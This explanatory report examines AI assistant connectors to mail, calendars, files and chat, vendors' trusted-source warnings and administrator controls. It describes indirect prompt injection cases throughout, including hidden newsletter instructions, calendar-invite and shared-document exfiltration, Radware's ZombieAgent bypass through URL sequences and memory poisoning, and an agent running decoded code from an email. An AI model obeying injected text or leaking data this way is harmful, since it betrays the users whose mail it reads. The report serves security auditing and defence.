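# Trusted-source warnings and administrator controls for AI assistant connectors: who carries the risk

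## How connectors work and what the trusted-source warning is

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers from its training and from the text the user puts into the conversation. A connector is a link that also lets the assistant read from, and sometimes act in, another service, such as a Gmail mailbox, a calendar or a file store. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now calls its connectors apps, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, still calls them connectors. Vendors usually give users some form of trusted-source warning, which advises them to connect only servers, developers, apps or accounts that they trust. This advice is fairly easy to understand for the connected software, but it is less clear for a mailbox, because the owner does not choose who writes to it.

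Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, to offer an assistant their data and actions. The project's introduction to Model Context Protocol compares it to a USB-C port and lists Claude and ChatGPT among the assistants that support it. MCP divides the work among a host, servers and clients. The host is the application the user interacts with. A server is a program that offers data and tools. A tool is a single operation the model can call, such as searching a mailbox. Each server has its own client, which carries messages between it and the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host enforces consent and handles authorization, and that no server can read the whole conversation or look into another server. These rules protect connectors from one another, but they protect the model less, because the host gathers what all the servers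 return.

### From sign-in to reply

On Anthropic's business plans, an owner of the company's Claude account has to switch on the Google connectors, and then each employee has to sign in to Google, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. After that, an employee can ask Claude questions such as "what needs a reply today?" The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets a service give an outside app access to an account without giving it the password. Google divides that access into scopes, which are permissions such as reading or sending mail, and asks the employee to approve the ones the app requests.

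This screen can offer less choice than it appears to. ChatGPT users must approve every permission that their selected Google apps request, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* gives only one way to grant less, which is to select fewer apps. By contrast, xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar* describes a base connection for its assistant, Grok, that can only read, with writing and sending as later additions. Claude and ChatGPT get no access beyond what the account holder already has, but for a mailbox that limit is wide, since the account holder can read everything in it.

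Now the employee types the question. The model generates a call to a search tool, and the connector runs the search in Gmail and returns a list of matching threads. The model then requests the full text of the threads that look relevant. All of this text joins the vendor's standing instructions and the employee's question in the model's context, which is the text it uses to produce its next words. The model then writes its answer, for example that a customer wants a delivery date and a colleague is waiting for comments on a draft.

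The employee may also want Claude to answer the customer. The *Gmail* entry in Anthropic's connector directory lists 24 tools, including ones for sending, replying and forwarding. By default, Claude shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the action, before it uses any of these three. In Auto mode, Claude can use them without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. ChatGPT's settings similarly range from asking every time to allowing all actions, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review. These settings determine when the assistant asks for approval, but they don't change the access the user granted at sign-in, which lasts until someone disconnects the account.

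Sending email is a recent addition to Claude's Gmail connector. An older page of Anthropic's documentation described the connector as read-only. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported the change and advised keeping the approval prompt on. An administrator who approved the connector based on the old description would have to review it again.

OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives, so the user does not have to ask a question each time. The user can limit the trigger by sender or subject, according to OpenAI's answers on its Google apps, and a task that needs approval pauses until the user gives it. Without a sender or subject limit, though, a stranger's email both starts the task and becomes part of what the assistant reads.

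### Instructions inside the mail

Suppose a training company sends the employee a newsletter. At the bottom, in white letters on a white background, the company has added a line asking AI assistants to put this newsletter first in any list of messages that need a reply. When the employee asks the usual question the next morning, the search finds the newsletter, and the hidden line goes into the context with the rest of the text. The assistant then lists the newsletter first, above the customer's message.

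Nobody loses more than a minute, but the employee never saw the line, and its author has no access to the employee's assistant. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the assistant reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025) describes a similar case, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system will approve it. David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security.

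*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from a successful attack, which happens only when the model follows that instruction instead of the user's task. These models do not produce the same output every time, so the same instruction hidden in a newsletter might work on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

The vendor can't simply have the model ignore instructions in emails. David C explains why by comparing the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, for example, a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are small chunks of text, and predicts the next one. The vendor's rules, the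 employee's question and the newsletter all go through the same layers of the network.

Developers can put markers around an email to label it as outside material and train a model to give the user's instructions priority, and both measures help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current approaches best-effort heuristics. The task itself adds to the difficulty, because the model has to look for requests in the mail and take them seriously to work out what needs a reply. A rule to disregard every request in the mail would make the connector useless for this question. The model needs to report the customer's request without acting on the newsletter's.

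*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even perfect separation would not prevent all harm, because false data can do damage without any instruction. For example, an email that gives the wrong bank details for a supplier may contain no instruction to the assistant. If the employee then asks for a payment form with the supplier's details filled in, the wrong details go into the form.

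OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though one emailed attack from 2025 worked half the time in testing. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it covers only attacks the vendor has noticed. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and David C likewise tells security teams to expect some risk to remain after all controls are in place. He adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, the job may not suit a language model.

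### Three conditions for data theft

The newsletter only changed the order of a list. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes three conditions an attacker needs to steal data: the assistant has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant that meets all three conditions into fetching the data and sending it out.

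An email connector can meet all three conditions without any other tool. The mailbox holds private data, which may include contracts, medical letters and links for resetting the passwords to other accounts. It also contains text from outside, since anyone who knows the address can send mail to it. The third condition is an outward channel, meaning any route by which the assistant can send data out, and a connector that can send or forward mail provides one. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example in which a user asks an agent to respond to the overnight emails, one of them contains an attack, and the agent shares the user's bank statements with the attacker.

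Removing the send tool closes the most obvious way for data to leave, but others remain. A web address can carry data, because any text the assistant writes into it reaches the site's owner when the assistant opens the address, loads an image from it or gets the user to click on it. Web searches may also expose data, since OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its search queries. OpenAI also describes a safeguard, Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to pass something from the conversation to a third party, and then ask the user or block the transfer. The remaining risk depends on how well this safeguard works.

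The channel and the mailbox can also come from different connectors. Model Context Protocol's blog post on tool annotations (2026) argues that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on everything available in the session. Researchers have demonstrated a theft that began with a calendar event and sent the data out through a separate tool for running code. An administrator who reviews connectors one at a time and finds each acceptable can therefore approve a combination that meets all three conditions.

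Willison and OpenAI draw different practical lessons from much the same analysis. Willison tells users to avoid the combination altogether because, he argues, vendors can fix leaks in their own products but cannot protect people who mix tools themselves. OpenAI keeps the combination, adds confirmations and checks to the outward channel, and tries to limit the harm when an attack succeeds. The difference matters for the warning because a user who follows Willison's advice has little use for an assistant that both reads and sends mail.

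### Four meanings of "trusted"

The word "trusted" turns up at several points between the sign-in and the reply, and it means something different at each.

"Trusted source" can refer to the developer or server behind a connector. Anthropic's directory entry for Gmail uses it this way, in a line about using connectors only from developers one trusts. The risk is that the software might do something other than what its maker claims. The same risk exists in MCP. A server can label a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so the standard tells applications not to rely on such labels unless they come from a trusted server. According to the project's post, most applications in practice trust a server simply because the user installed it.

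"Trusted" is also an access setting that a company's Google administrator can give to an app. Google defines it as access to all Workspace services, including those the administrator has otherwise restricted. A narrower setting limits an app to specified scopes. Anthropic's help page advises administrators to set Claude to "Trusted" if the connectors do not work.

A user who connects a work mailbox also wants to be sure that it is the right account and belongs to them. OpenAI tells users to pick the account that already has access to the information they need. Most people would say they trust their own email account, and in this sense they are right.

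The remaining meaning of "trusted source" concerns content, and a single account can hold both trusted and untrusted content. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within bounds, treats a mailbox's contacts and drafts as trusted because the email program manages them, and received messages and attachments as untrusted because outsiders can write them. The training company's newsletter arrives through a connector from a reputable developer, in an app that the administrator has approved, from the employee's own account, but nobody looked at the newsletter itself in making any of those three decisions.

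### Two positions on the warning

Defenders of the warning see it as part of shared responsibility, a stated division of security duties in which the vendor hardens the product and customers decide what to connect and which actions to allow. OpenAI argues similarly that it explains the risks so that users can make informed decisions and lets organisations control which features their members may use.

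Critics say the warning is a disclaimer where there should be a risk assessment, meaning a documented account of what can go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, which controls apply, and who accepts the remaining risk. They argue that nobody can follow the advice for a mailbox that any stranger can write to, so the warning passes the risk to the user without reducing it.

An auditor choosing between these positions would do well to start with the wording of the warnings, because everything else depends on which meaning of "trusted" the vendor intends. The auditor can next establish who can put text into the connected account and what the administrator's controls can stop. People reading approval prompts have to catch whatever those controls let through, so the next step is to find out how well they can do that. After that come the vendor's own risk assessment, if one exists, and how a warning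 is treated under contracts, safety standards and the law. The auditor can then divide the responsibility between vendor, administrator and user.

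## Reading the warning: what vendors ask users to do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish help pages for people who give an assistant access to their mail and files. Between them, these pages ask users to judge the supplier of a connector and the content that arrives through it, watch what the assistant does, and accept a risk that the vendor has not removed. For each request, an auditor can work out what a user would need to know to comply, and whether complying would have stopped the training company's hidden line from reordering the employee's list.

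### Judging the supplier

In May 2025 Anthropic let customers connect Claude to MCP servers of their choice, a feature it then called custom integrations. Anthropic's *About Custom Integrations Using Remote MCP* told customers to add only integrations "from trusted organizations, listed directly on their websites". Someone who wants to connect a project tracker, for example, can avoid an impostor by copying the server's address from the tracker's own site. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Third party connectors with remote MCP* had shortened the advice to "Only connect to servers from trusted organizations" and pointed readers to a directory of connectors instead.

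Anthropic does some of the vetting itself and labels connectors with the result, as its *Connector verification* explains. Verified means Anthropic has reviewed the connector for quality and security. Community means an outside developer built it and it passed Anthropic's automated checks, but not an in-depth review. Claude reminds the user of this before they connect a Community connector. Custom means the user added the connector and Anthropic has not reviewed it.

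These labels help users choose between two connectors for the same service, since few users could do a security review themselves. But users still have to decide whether to trust a connector. Anthropic states that a listing does not change what a connector can do and that a developer can change a connector's tools at any time. It repeats its advice about trusted developers for every third-party connector, including Verified ones.

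OpenAI's test sounds stricter. In *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, OpenAI tells customers to add a custom app only "if you know and trust the underlying application". Its *App Security Whitepaper*, written for enterprise customers in June 2026, raises this to "know and fully trust". OpenAI does not vet these apps, and in *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* it makes the customer responsible for doing so. A company that wrote its own server can pass this test, because it can read the code and knows who maintains it. If another firm runs the server, an administrator can look at the firm's reputation and its contract, but will usually have to rely on the firm's own account of what the software does.

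OpenAI has taken over part of this job. After an administrator approves a custom server for a workspace, ChatGPT uses a fixed copy of the server's tools and their inputs, and later changes don't take effect until an administrator reviews them. Anthropic tells its users to monitor for "unexpected changes in tool behavior", which would require them to remember how each tool behaved before.

Both vendors also ask users to check the permissions a connector requests at sign-in, but users may not be able to tell whether the list includes more than the connector needs. According to Anthropic, when a connector does not state which permissions it needs, Claude requests the ones that the connector's sign-in server publishes, and these may be broader than necessary.

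With Gmail, the employee can follow all of this advice to the letter and Claude will still read the newsletter.

### No vendor says "trusted accounts"

The warnings in the four vendors' connector help pages refer to servers, developers, organisations and applications. None tells users to connect only accounts they trust. The closest wording is in Anthropic's general guide to connectors, which in early December 2026 advised users to "Only connect services you trust and need for your workflows". That advice covers a mailbox, because Gmail is a service, but a user can trust Gmail without trusting everyone who sends mail there.

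Critics of the warnings can fairly complain that the advice is mostly easy to follow but does little about the danger in a mailbox. They can't fairly accuse the vendors of asking users to vouch for every stranger who might write to them, because the vendors did not ask for that. Anthropic's 2025 text shows how this gap in the advice came about. It described prompt injection as something that "malicious MCP servers" might do, so it sensibly advised users to connect only to trusted servers. That advice helps against a server built to attack Claude, but not when a trustworthy server passes on a malicious email.

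Defenders can fairly reply that malicious servers exist and that a warning about them should focus on servers. I think the critics' argument still holds, because the same companies sell connectors to mailboxes and need to offer some advice about those too.

The word "need" may be the more useful one in Anthropic's sentence. A user who only wants help with a calendar can keep every email away from the assistant by leaving Gmail unconnected, without having to judge the senders.

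### Judging the content

Google does discuss senders, perhaps because its assistant, Gemini, reads Google's own mail service and there is no outside supplier to vet. In April 2026, Google's help page on malicious content described how an attacker can share something with a user who then unintentionally refers to it in a prompt. When Gemini detects malicious content, it may warn the user, leave that content out or refuse to answer. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not provide a summary at all.

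Google also asks users to heed Gmail's warnings, avoid links from untrustworthy sources and use "caution when interacting with shared content from unknown senders". This is reasonable advice for a file from a stranger, because a user who is suspicious of the name can choose not to ask Gemini about the file.

The warning is much harder to follow with a question like "what needs a reply today?", because the assistant picks the messages and reads them before the user sees who sent them. The user could first go through the inbox and remove anything suspicious, but that would leave the assistant little to do. An unknown sender is also a poor sign of danger. The employee in the newsletter example knows the training company, and a sales team's address exists to receive mail from strangers.

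Some of OpenAI's advice limits the effect of bad content without requiring anyone to identify it. In its guide to prompt injection, OpenAI recommends giving an agent access only to the data a task requires. It also warns against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since these make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Users can follow both recommendations, and doing so probably helps, but OpenAI says its guidance "may not prevent every prompt injection". The employee's question was already fairly narrow, and the newsletter's line was written specifically for it.

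Enterprise customers can replace users' judgement about senders with a rule. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, administrators can limit an assistant's email search to approved senders.

### Watching the assistant

Vendors also ask users to supervise the assistant. In 2025 Anthropic told users to review Claude's requests to use tools, to "pay attention to tool inputs & outputs", and to click "Allow always" only for a server and tool they trusted to run unsupervised. In its guide to prompt injection, OpenAI asks users to check the details before they confirm an action such as sending an email. In *ChatGPT Developer mode*, which covers a setting for people who build and test connectors, OpenAI tells them they can expand each tool call and inspect the full data.

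Checking a tool's outputs takes much more work than checking its inputs. The input to a sending tool is a recipient and a message, which a person can read in a few seconds. The output of a search tool is the text of every email the assistant fetched. Someone who opened that output would probably find the newsletter's hidden line, because the assistant receives plain text, without the white lettering that hid the line. But they would have to read the whole batch of mail, which is the job they wanted to hand over.

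Users' ability to watch what a tool does also depends on being asked to approve it. Anthropic noted in its 2025 text that in Research, a mode in which Claude works through many sources on its own, Claude could use connected tools "automatically without further approval". It therefore told users that, before starting, they should switch off any tool that could write to another application. This is a good instruction because users can carry it out completely and do not have to notice anything afterwards.

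Enterprise administrators also have a supervisory role. OpenAI's whitepaper tells those who use Developer mode to monitor for prompt injection, model errors that destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal data. But administrators are not present in employees' conversations. Where a customer has logs, administrators can use them to see what an app received and returned, but only after the assistant has acted.

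### Accepting a risk

OpenAI goes further than the other three in asking for consent. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. It also introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outside connections. OpenAI argued that some users may be comfortable with risks the industry has not fully addressed, and that they should be able to decide for themselves.

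By about the end of August 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* contained a firmer warning. It named prompt injection as the most common risk behind the label, excluded labelled features from the standard warranties for OpenAI's generally available services, and told users to turn them on only if they "understand and are comfortable with the additional risks". OpenAI also loosened its condition for removing a label. In February it wrote that it "will remove" a label once security advances had sufficiently mitigated the risk for general use, but the later text said it "may remove" one once the risks are "reasonably mitigated".

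Users can easily leave a feature off, but understanding the risk is harder because the label doesn't include how often attacks succeed. OpenAI has called resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem", so it could not give a reassuring number for every attack. A user can honestly report being comfortable without knowing the success rate or that the problem is unsolved.

Someone who only connects a mailbox may also never see the label. OpenAI's standard example in both versions is network access for Codex. In its general guide to connected apps, OpenAI uses "elevated risk" only for the "Allow all actions" setting, which lets an app act without further confirmation. The guide does not apply the phrase to reading mail, although that is how the hidden instructions reach the assistant.

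OpenAI also uses tick boxes. Customers no longer have to turn on Developer mode, which OpenAI describes as "powerful but dangerous", before adding a custom MCP server through the Plugins page. Instead, they read a risk warning for each server and tick "I understand and want to continue". This puts the warning next to the decision, which is better than a general caution accepted months ago. The change also makes it easier for people who are not developers to get past the warning.

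In healthcare workspaces, an administrator who enables an app may see a warning about protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable patient data, and selects "I understand and accept these risks" to continue. OpenAI says this acknowledgement does not authorise the app to process the data or change the customer's Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires for suppliers who handle such data. The administrator therefore accepts the risks and gains only the ability to continue. Because the warning concerns patient data, the acknowledgement is not evidence that hospitals have accepted the risk of prompt injection.

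Microsoft asks for none of this in its guide to connecting its consumer assistant, Copilot, to services that include Gmail and Outlook.com. In May 2026 Microsoft told users that they are "always in control" of which services Copilot is connected to, but this doesn't give them control over the messages in those services. The guide has no advice on trusted sources and doesn't mention prompt injection. Its examples are all searches and lookups, so there may be less to warn about than with an assistant that sends mail.

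### Help pages and product notices

A vendor's main page on connectors may not mention prompt injection. Anthropic's general guide did not mention it in early December 2026, and neither did its page on Google connectors in late November. The Google page cautions users about Auto mode but doesn't explain what might cause a risky action. OpenAI's guide to connected apps doesn't mention prompt injection either. Its page for administrators does, and says that OpenAI's safeguards "do not eliminate" the risk. An administrator who reads that page therefore knows about a risk that employees may not know about.

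Users may find more information in the product itself. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, from September 2026, reported that Claude warns about prompt injection when a user first allows it to send emails. The article did not quote the notice, so it is unclear whether the notice only describes the danger or asks the user to do something about it. An auditor can get the wording by connecting a test account, asking Claude to send an email and keeping a copy of what appears.

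If Engadget is right, the warning comes at a sensible moment, when a person is about to give Claude a way to send data out. But it would miss people who only let Claude read their mail, and data can leave in ways other than sending. It could also miss an owner who enables Gmail for a whole company. The owner might do so after reading the help page, and each employee would later see the warning on their own.

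The older Anthropic documentation page that calls the Gmail connector read-only was still online on 1 December 2026. Someone who relied on it would not expect approval prompts for sending email or see a need for them.

### From reading to sending

The early versions of the Gmail connector had no real warning. Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* explained that Claude could not create or modify emails, and covered privacy and citations without mentioning trust or injected instructions. Warnings about the assistant's behaviour appeared when it gained the ability to act. In August 2026, Schoon's 9to5Google article *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* quoted Anthropic's assurance that "By default, Claude asks for your approval before each of these actions". By late November, Anthropic had qualified that sentence with the words "outside Auto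 mode".

Anthropic's advice on custom connectors got shorter over roughly the same period. The notice of May 2025 suggested that users take precautions "to isolate Claude from sensitive data". This was demanding, but it addressed one of the three conditions for data theft that Willison describes, and users could do it without recognising an attack. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Custom Connectors Using Remote MCP* no longer included this advice in January 2026, though most of the longer advice remained. By May 2026 Anthropic had reduced its advice on prompt injection in the documentation to "Be aware of prompt injection risks; Claude has built-in protections", which gives users no specific action to take. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have kept advising users to isolate Claude from sensitive data while offering to connect it to their inboxes.

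OpenAI began with stronger warnings because it began with a feature for developers. When ChatGPT gained full MCP support in September 2025, including tools that could make changes, The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI warned of prompt injection and unintended write operations. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* described an attack that week that put its instructions in the text of a calendar event. OpenAI's help centre correctly told users at the time that custom connectors were for developers, but this did not address the risk of an invitation from a stranger.

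OpenAI's promise about confirmation also weakened. In June 2026 its whitepaper stated that write operations on custom servers "are designed to always require explicit user confirmation". By November the wording on its help page for these servers was "may ask for confirmation", depending on the app's permissions and the action. OpenAI added that it may block some especially risky actions, so the newer arrangement is not necessarily less safe. But a company that approved a server in the summer because employees would confirm every change has reason to reread the help page.

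These are the vendors' main requests, in their own words, each with a judgement of whether an ordinary user or administrator could carry it out.

| Vendor and date | Wording | Kind of request | Could a user carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Only connect to servers from trusted organizations" | Judge the supplier | Partly. The user can check who runs a server, but not what it does with data. |
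| Anthropic, December 2026 | "Only connect services you trust and need" | Judge the supplier | Yes, but trusting Gmail does nothing about the mail in it. |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "know and trust the underlying application" | Judge the supplier | Yes for a company's own server, partly for anyone else's. |
| Google, April 2026 | "Use caution when interacting with shared content from unknown senders" | Judge the content | Yes for a file the user picks, hardly for emails that Gemini picks. |
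| Anthropic, May 2025 | "pay attention to tool inputs & outputs" | Watch the assistant | Inputs yes. Outputs only by reading all the mail. |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "review the details to ensure the action looks correct" | Watch the assistant | Yes, if a prompt appears and shows enough detail. |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | "understand and are comfortable with the additional risks" | Accept a risk | The user can leave the feature off, but has no figure for the risk. |
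| OpenAI, November 2026, healthcare | "I understand and accept these risks" | Accept a risk | An administrator can select it, but this protects no data. |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | "always in control" | None | There is nothing to carry out. |

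## Checking who can put text into the connected account

Trusting a connector's supplier does not settle who can write to the connected account. For each connector, an auditor needs to know who can add text, whether the account owner must act before the assistant can read it, and which of the provider's settings restrict such access. The answers differ considerably between mail, calendars, shared files and team chat.

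### Mail, calendars, files and chat

Email is the most open of these. PromptArmor, a security company, found that an unopened email in an inbox was enough to make an AI tool leak the full contents of several other emails. PromptArmor had hidden its instructions in white text but noted that the attack did not depend on hiding them.

Mail settings do little to keep out messages from strangers. Blocking a sender works only after that sender has written once, and a spam filter is unlikely to stop an ordinary newsletter with one odd line at the bottom. A company could accept mail only from approved addresses, but most companies want to hear from new customers. The approved-sender limit that OpenAI offers enterprise customers is more practical because it applies to ChatGPT's search instead of the mailbox. Employees can still receive and read a stranger's message, but the search leaves it out.

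Google Calendar can add invitations automatically, so a stranger's text may be in the calendar before its owner has responded. Tom's Hardware recommended changing the "Automatically add invitations" setting so that only invitations from known senders, or ones the user has accepted, appear. Google Workspace administrators can set a safer default for the whole organisation. This is better than a warning because somebody changes the setting once and nobody has to assess each invitation. However, invitations usually arrive by email too, so if the employee has also connected Gmail, the assistant may find the same text there.

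Data can also leave an account through new calendar events. In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the security firm Miggo reported that instructions in a calendar invitation could make Google's assistant create a new event containing summaries of the user's private meetings.

If outsiders can share documents into the account, they can put text into it much as they can by email. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* described an attack by Zenity, another security firm, that could begin with someone sharing a document into the victim's Google Drive. When the victim then asked ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, it instead looked for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and sent them to an outside server.

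Anyone with editing rights can also change a file after its owner has checked it, which isn't possible with received mail. Organisations can usually restrict sharing with outsiders. Users can reduce the risk by giving the assistant one named file instead of letting it search the whole drive.

Fewer people can put text into team chat, because someone has to admit them to the workspace or channel first. The outside writers are mostly guests, people from other companies in shared channels, and automated tools that post content such as web-form entries. An administrator can list all of these and remove the ones nobody needs.

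Colleagues also bring in outside text, sometimes with good intentions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Security staff then shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, so it got there without a guest or a stolen password. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, and the team added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

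| Account | Who can add text | Must the owner act first? | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone with the address | No | Limiting the assistant's search to approved senders |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | No, if the calendar adds invitations automatically | Adding only invitations from known senders, or accepted ones |
| Shared files | Anyone who can share a file into the account or edit one already there | No for a shared file, yes for a file the user uploads | Restricting outside sharing, or choosing one file at a time |
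| Team chat | Members, guests, partner companies and automated tools | Someone must first admit the writer or the tool | Limiting guests, shared channels and automated posts |

Email is the most open of these accounts and also a popular one to connect. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 Menlo report on consumer AI in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, compared with 31% for messaging apps, 29% for cloud storage and 27% for calendars.

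### A mailbox with a known-senders rule

Suppose the employee from the newsletter example receives 1,000 messages a month. The employee wants to follow the trusted-source advice properly, so the company lets the assistant read only messages from people the employee has written to before. The figures below are invented, but an administrator could replace them with counts from a real mailbox.

| Sender | Messages a month | Still readable under the rule | Of those, containing an outsider's words |
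|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 380 | 380 | 30 with forwarded enquiries |
| Customers and suppliers | 270 | 270 | 15 with forwarded text, 2 from a stolen account |
| Newsletters and automatic notices | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 47 |

Before the rule, the assistant could read 397 messages that came from strangers, bulk senders or a stolen account, or that carried forwarded text. With the rule, it can read 47, about 88% fewer. The excluded messages include the training company's newsletter. An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of addresses would mostly fail against this mailbox.

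The 47 messages still give an attacker targeting this company ways to get text in, and one may be enough. The simplest would be to write to the company's public enquiries address and wait for a colleague to forward the message. The mail program records the colleague as the sender, and the rule can't detect that someone else wrote the lower half. A customer who replies at the bottom of a long thread can bring in other people's text the same way.

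The two messages from the supplier's stolen account are harder still, because they come from the right address and may continue a real conversation. AI assistants could make such thefts easier. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Zenity's researchers used a browser agent's access to Gmail to obtain an emailed sign-in link for Claude.ai, which could have let them into the victim's Claude account and any connectors authorised there, including Gmail and Slack. An attacker with that access can write to the victim's contacts as a known sender. This was laboratory work, so it doesn't show how many known senders have lost control of their accounts.

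The rule would also keep useful messages from the assistant. If 25 of the 160 strangers were new customers, the assistant would leave out all 25 when the employee asked what needs a reply today. It would miss delivery notices and booking changes too. The company could let those back in by counting every organisation the employee has signed up with as known, which most people would consider reasonable. But the assistant could then read 840 messages, including the newsletter with the hidden line.

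The rule makes little sense for a sales or recruitment address, which exists to receive mail from strangers. It may suit other mailboxes. Someone who wants help only with internal projects could limit the assistant to mail from colleagues and lose very little, although the 30 forwarded enquiries would still get through. *Agent-Sentry* trusts no received mail, so it avoids sorting senders. That fits the facts better than a list of trusted senders, but something other than the sender's name then has to limit what the assistant does next.

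### Three attacks through ordinary accounts

In September 2025, Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, a company that monitors how businesses use AI, published a demonstration of how a stranger could use a calendar invitation to attack a ChatGPT user. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the invitation contained instructions to search the victim's inbox for sensitive information and email it to the attacker. The attack began when the victim asked ChatGPT to look at the calendar and help prepare for the day, even if the victim had not accepted the invitation.

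Miyamura wrote that the attacker needed only the victim's email address, but the attack also required the victim to have connected their mail and calendar, to be using ChatGPT's developer mode, and to approve the assistant's actions by hand. Miyamura expected ordinary people to approve without much thought.

EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI because it relied on a known class of weakness that affects other assistants too. That meant there was no specific fix to announce, and the practical remedy was the calendar setting described above. Users could also turn off ChatGPT's automatic use of Google connectors, so that a casual question about the day would not bring in calendar text unless they selected the calendar as a source. Another remedy is EdisonWatch's own *OpenEdison*, a program that sits between an assistant and its tools and blocks dangerous combinations of actions, though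 the company has a commercial interest in recommending it.

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack of the same name that Radware developed. The attacker needed only to send an email, and the attack did not depend on the user's approval. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT read the inbox, found the attacker's message and followed its instructions. The data left through OpenAI's own servers before the user saw any answer.

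An attack like this can also leave the assistant's answer intact. *Control at Stake* (2025), a study of AI agents that handle email, describes hijacking an agent so that it runs the attacker's commands while still completing the user's original request. The employee could get a good list of messages to answer and have no reason to look further.

After an earlier Radware attack of this type, ShadowLeak, which also began with an email, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware got around this by supplying ready-made addresses and having ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the stolen text. Radware reported the new attack on 26 September 2025. The company that handles OpenAI's bug reports reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Users who connected Gmail during those 81 days could not have avoided the attack by choosing a more reputable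 connector.

Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reported that OpenAI responded by stopping the agent from opening links found in emails, with some exceptions. This closes one way for data to leave but does not change who can write to the mailbox, so another attack could start there if somebody finds a different way to get data out.

Radware also tried to make the attack last. The user gave ChatGPT a file, and instructions in the file changed ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering anything. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory after a connector in the same chat, but Radware found that it could still use memory first and then a connector. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to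 give harmful advice. The Next Web's *AI agent security four attacks one flaw* describes a related experiment in which researchers planted a false memory with a single email. Deleting the file or email afterwards might not help, because the instruction or false fact is now stored in memory.

In another variant, ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which sent the same malicious email to each address. A known-senders rule might well have kept this variant from spreading, since the emails came from the attacker and not from the victim's account.

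In 2026 Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. The researchers first sent an email containing hidden instructions, which Manus recognised as malicious and reported to the owner. The researchers concluded that Manus had started to follow the instructions before a safeguard interrupted it. They then disguised a harmless piece of code in a form that programmers rarely use. According to TechRadar, Manus decoded the code, ran it on the server, and warned the owner only afterwards.

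No data leaked in this test because the researchers chose harmless code. The test still shows that a stranger's email could become a running program, which is much worse than a reordered list. TechRadar's account does not include the user's request or explain how the fix works. Salt Labs reported the weakness through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and said it can no longer be exploited.

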